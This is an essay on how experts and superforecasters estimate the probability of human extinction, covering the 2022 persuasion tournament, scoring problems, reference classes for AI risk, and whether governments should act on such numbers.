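These ratings are themselves the informal judgement of three experts, but the review gives good reasons for the low ones. The best-known philosophical argument, the doomsday argument, assumes that a person alive today is unlikely to be among the first 5% of all humans who will ever live. If so, the total will probably be less than 20 times the number born so far. One version gives less than a 2.5% chance that humanity will die out within 5,100 years, and another gives a 20% chance within a century.

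Estimates from simple models can vary even more. Two groups used the same model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from research that makes influenza more dangerous, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Prediction markets let people bet on outcomes, but nobody could collect on a correct bet that humanity will go extinct. One proposal is to reward winners with access to survival shelters.

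A less obvious problem with surveys is that multiplying the median answers to two questions can give a different result from the median of the experts' overall estimates. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that someone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and the chance that it would then cause extinction. The first says 90% and 1%, the second 50% and 50%, and the third 10% and 90%. The median answer to each question is 50%, and multiplying the medians gives a 25% risk of extinction. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 0.9%, 25% and 9%, and the median of those is 9%.

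Beard and colleagues concluded that no method is best for every purpose, that researchers should use Delphi and similar panels much more, and that poor estimates continue to circulate where better ones exist. They think reputation is part of the reason, because people look less credible when they state their doubts and can be shown to be wrong when they state their reasoning. They recommend following the UN's climate panel, which reports how likely something is separately from how confident its authors are in that judgement.

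Seth Baum replied, in a summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, that most of these estimates were not of existential catastrophe. The review set the threshold at the collapse of civilisation, but a typical source estimated the chance of an event such as a nuclear war, not the chance that civilisation would collapse as a result. The review included a warning that severity was a separate question. Baum also noticed that the methods that scored well on rigour, uncertainty and utility scored poorly on accessibility, and he concluded that there are no shortcuts to good risk analysis.

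Baum also argued that a numerical risk estimate matters only if it could change a decision. If a measure reduces a risk and has no drawbacks, people should adopt it whether the risk is large or small. Officials often make important decisions without such estimates, and may learn more from the analysis behind an estimate than from the number itself.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, largely agreed. They accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but argued that the field is so undeveloped that researchers could easily improve on both. Writing down the reasons for an estimate, for instance, takes almost no effort. They also noted that a term like "existential catastrophe" partly expresses a value judgement, so research alone cannot settle where the threshold should lie.

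### The persuasion tournament

When the review appeared, no superforecasters had tried to estimate the risk of human extinction. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in contests to predict world events. In the original research they outperformed specialists and intelligence analysts, but their advantage shrank considerably for events more than a year away.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 people to forecast extinction risks. About half were superforecasters and half were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related subjects. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, participants first made forecasts alone, then joined an online group made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Finally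 the organisers merged the groups, and everyone debated and revised their forecasts again. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments.

The main results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the discussion below it. A catastrophe here means at least a tenth of humanity dying within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
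|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

After four months of debate with money at stake, the two sides disagreed about as much as before. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if they were looking to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when a wrong forecast won't embarrass anyone for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

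Some participants blamed the format. They argued with strangers in comment threads, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject before they arrived. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The experts were also an unusual group, in that about 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which pays close attention to existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war as well. This could mean that the hazards are linked, but the same pattern would appear if the estimates came partly from a general outlook on how dangerous the world is.

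In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, since the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would be larger than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

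### How the early forecasts scored

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

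The climate questions weaken the case for trusting the experts about AI. The experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but were closer to the truth only on AI. On climate, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

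Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but the typical individual in either group did no better than a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend formula.

The institute also found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, including extinction, were all close to zero. A version of Cooke's weighting based on these test questions would therefore have had little systematic effect on the tournament's estimate, even if everyone agreed that the questions were a fair test.

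The next set of forecasting questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer will be evidence about the pace of AI, but people who agree about the pace can still disagree about whether AI will cause human extinction.

### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

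Forecasters are usually judged by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If humanity is still here in 2100, the tournament's two median forecasts for AI will score:

Superforecasters: 0.0038² ≈ 0.00001

Experts: 0.03² = 0.0009

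Both scores are almost perfect. If humanity is extinct, nobody will calculate them.

Humanity's survival until 2100 is only 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' estimate as under the experts'. For survival to favour the superforecasters' estimate by 20 to 1, humanity would have to survive about 112 such periods in a row at an unchanged level of risk, which would take almost 9,000 years. The rest of the century will therefore hardly test an expert's 3% estimate of extinction, whereas a weather forecaster's 3% can be checked against hundreds of days with the same forecast.

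Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the field as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". One proxy used in the tournament was how well people predicted each other's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. But predicting other people's forecasts is a different skill from predicting events, and the whole group can be wrong. This proxy is therefore another substitute outcome that nobody can check against the real one.

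### The same numbers in the news

For its October 2026 ranking of 17 threats to health, the *Lancet* commission modelled how much healthy life people could save. Dockrill (2026) reports in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* that the study, by Christopher Murray and colleagues, singles out malicious AI and nuclear war followed by famine as having "extinction potential".

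Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traces the commission's extinction probabilities to the 2022 tournament. For extinction caused by AI, superforecasters gave 0.4% and specialists gave 3%. The commission used these forecasts because it had no historical record to model, but they were made before AI chatbots came into wide use, by people who turned out to have underestimated AI. The outcomes also don't quite match, since the tournament's question was about extinction caused by AI, while the commission's category is malicious use.

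A rough calculation shows how much depends on which group one believes. If extinction cost each of 8 billion people 40 years of healthy life, the total would be 320 billion years:

Superforecasters: 320 billion × 0.4% ≈ 1.3 billion years

Experts: 320 billion × 3% ≈ 9.6 billion years

The commission listed threats that could cause the loss of more than a billion healthy years, so extinction from AI only just qualifies on the lower estimate. Obesity accounts for 23.1 billion avoidable lost years, more than either estimate for extinction from AI. Ranking AI as the greater threat requires a higher probability of extinction, a large toll from disasters short of extinction, or some value placed on the generations who would never be born.

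The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are very unlikely to cause extinction this century. It left out mirror bacteria because nobody has made them and it is too early to quantify the danger. Readers of the ranking therefore cannot tell whether experts measured an omitted hazard and found it small or have not been able to measure it.

More recent estimates mostly come from individuals. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, though that need not mean extinction. Both know a great deal about AI, but these are single opinions about different outcomes, and Beard and colleagues gave single opinions the lowest possible mark for handling uncertainty.

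### Choosing a reference class for AI

Good forecasters usually begin with a base rate and adjust it. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff found several base rates that might apply to AI more capable than people. The table gives the resulting probability of extinction. Each average gives more weight to the comparisons Freitas-Groff considered more informative.

| If advanced AI is like... | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
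|---|---|---|---|
| A much more intelligent species, and people are like the animals it displaces | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI systems so far | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Consumer products with serious defects | Almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |

The averages for the first two rows differ by a factor of more than 1,000. The first row includes the share of large animals that died out soon after humans arrived, and the last row includes recalls of cars and meat. The estimated chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines the classes. Freitas-Groff also estimated that 5% to 60% of the resources people now control would pass to AI, using comparisons such as the share of land that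 humans have taken over and the share of wealth that governments and companies hold. On these comparisons, AI is much more likely to take over a large part of the world than to cause human extinction.

The row for inventions shows how little data some of these figures are based on. No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate depends on a prior equivalent to having seen half an extinction in one invention. A list of seven threatening inventions then gives 0.5 ÷ 8, or 6.3%, and a list of 81 gives 0.5 ÷ 82, or 0.6%. The estimate can therefore differ tenfold depending on whether "weapons" counts as one invention or each weapon is listed separately.

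Critics call this sort of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep proposing classes that favor its conclusion. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others and that the exercise at least shows what a person has to believe to reach their estimate. Someone who expects extinction is probably thinking of what humans did to mammoths, and someone who doesn't is probably thinking of earlier scares. Identifying these comparisons helps explain a disagreement but can't settle it. The CDC can sort newborns by birth weight and see whether its predictions improve, but nobody can find out whether AI belongs in a class with the extinction of mammoths or with car recalls except by building it.

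### Whether governments should use such numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. In their view, a probability can come from past cases, a well-tested theory or personal judgement, and estimates of AI extinction rest on personal judgement because there are no past cases and no such theory. They also argued that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's hunch does not meet that standard.

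Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object that moral views can also be hidden in the numbers. They point out that humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe, under Bostrom's definition, if it lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress. Most people would probably disagree. Two forecasters who expect the same future could therefore give very different probabilities of catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp also worry that a small and unrepresentative group is making judgements that affect everybody, and want a wider range of researchers and more public deliberation. Asking only about extinction, as the tournament did for some questions, avoids most of the problem of definition but does not make the group of forecasters more representative.

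A government cannot avoid acting on some probability, even if it never states one. Suppose a safety programme would cut the risk of extinction from AI this century by 1% of its current level, and the same money spent on health care would save 10,000 lives. By the same arithmetic as for precautions against nuclear war, and counting only the 8 billion people alive now, the programme would be expected to save more lives than the health care if the risk is above 1 in 8,000.

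A government that wants to save as many lives as possible but rejects the programme is acting as if the risk were lower than that. If it has never written down this implicit estimate, nobody can question it. Beard and colleagues make a similar point about choosing between hazards, and about technologies that reduce one risk while increasing another. Both require comparing the sizes of the risks.

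I think the objections are right about precision and wrong about use.

The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are both far above 1 in 8,000, so a government could fund this programme without deciding which group to believe. If the money could instead save a million lives, the threshold would rise to 1.25%, which lies between the two estimates. The choice would then depend on which group is right, and four months of paid argument did not reduce their disagreement. It would also depend on whether the programme cuts the risk by a hundredth, and there is even less evidence for that figure than for the size of the risk.
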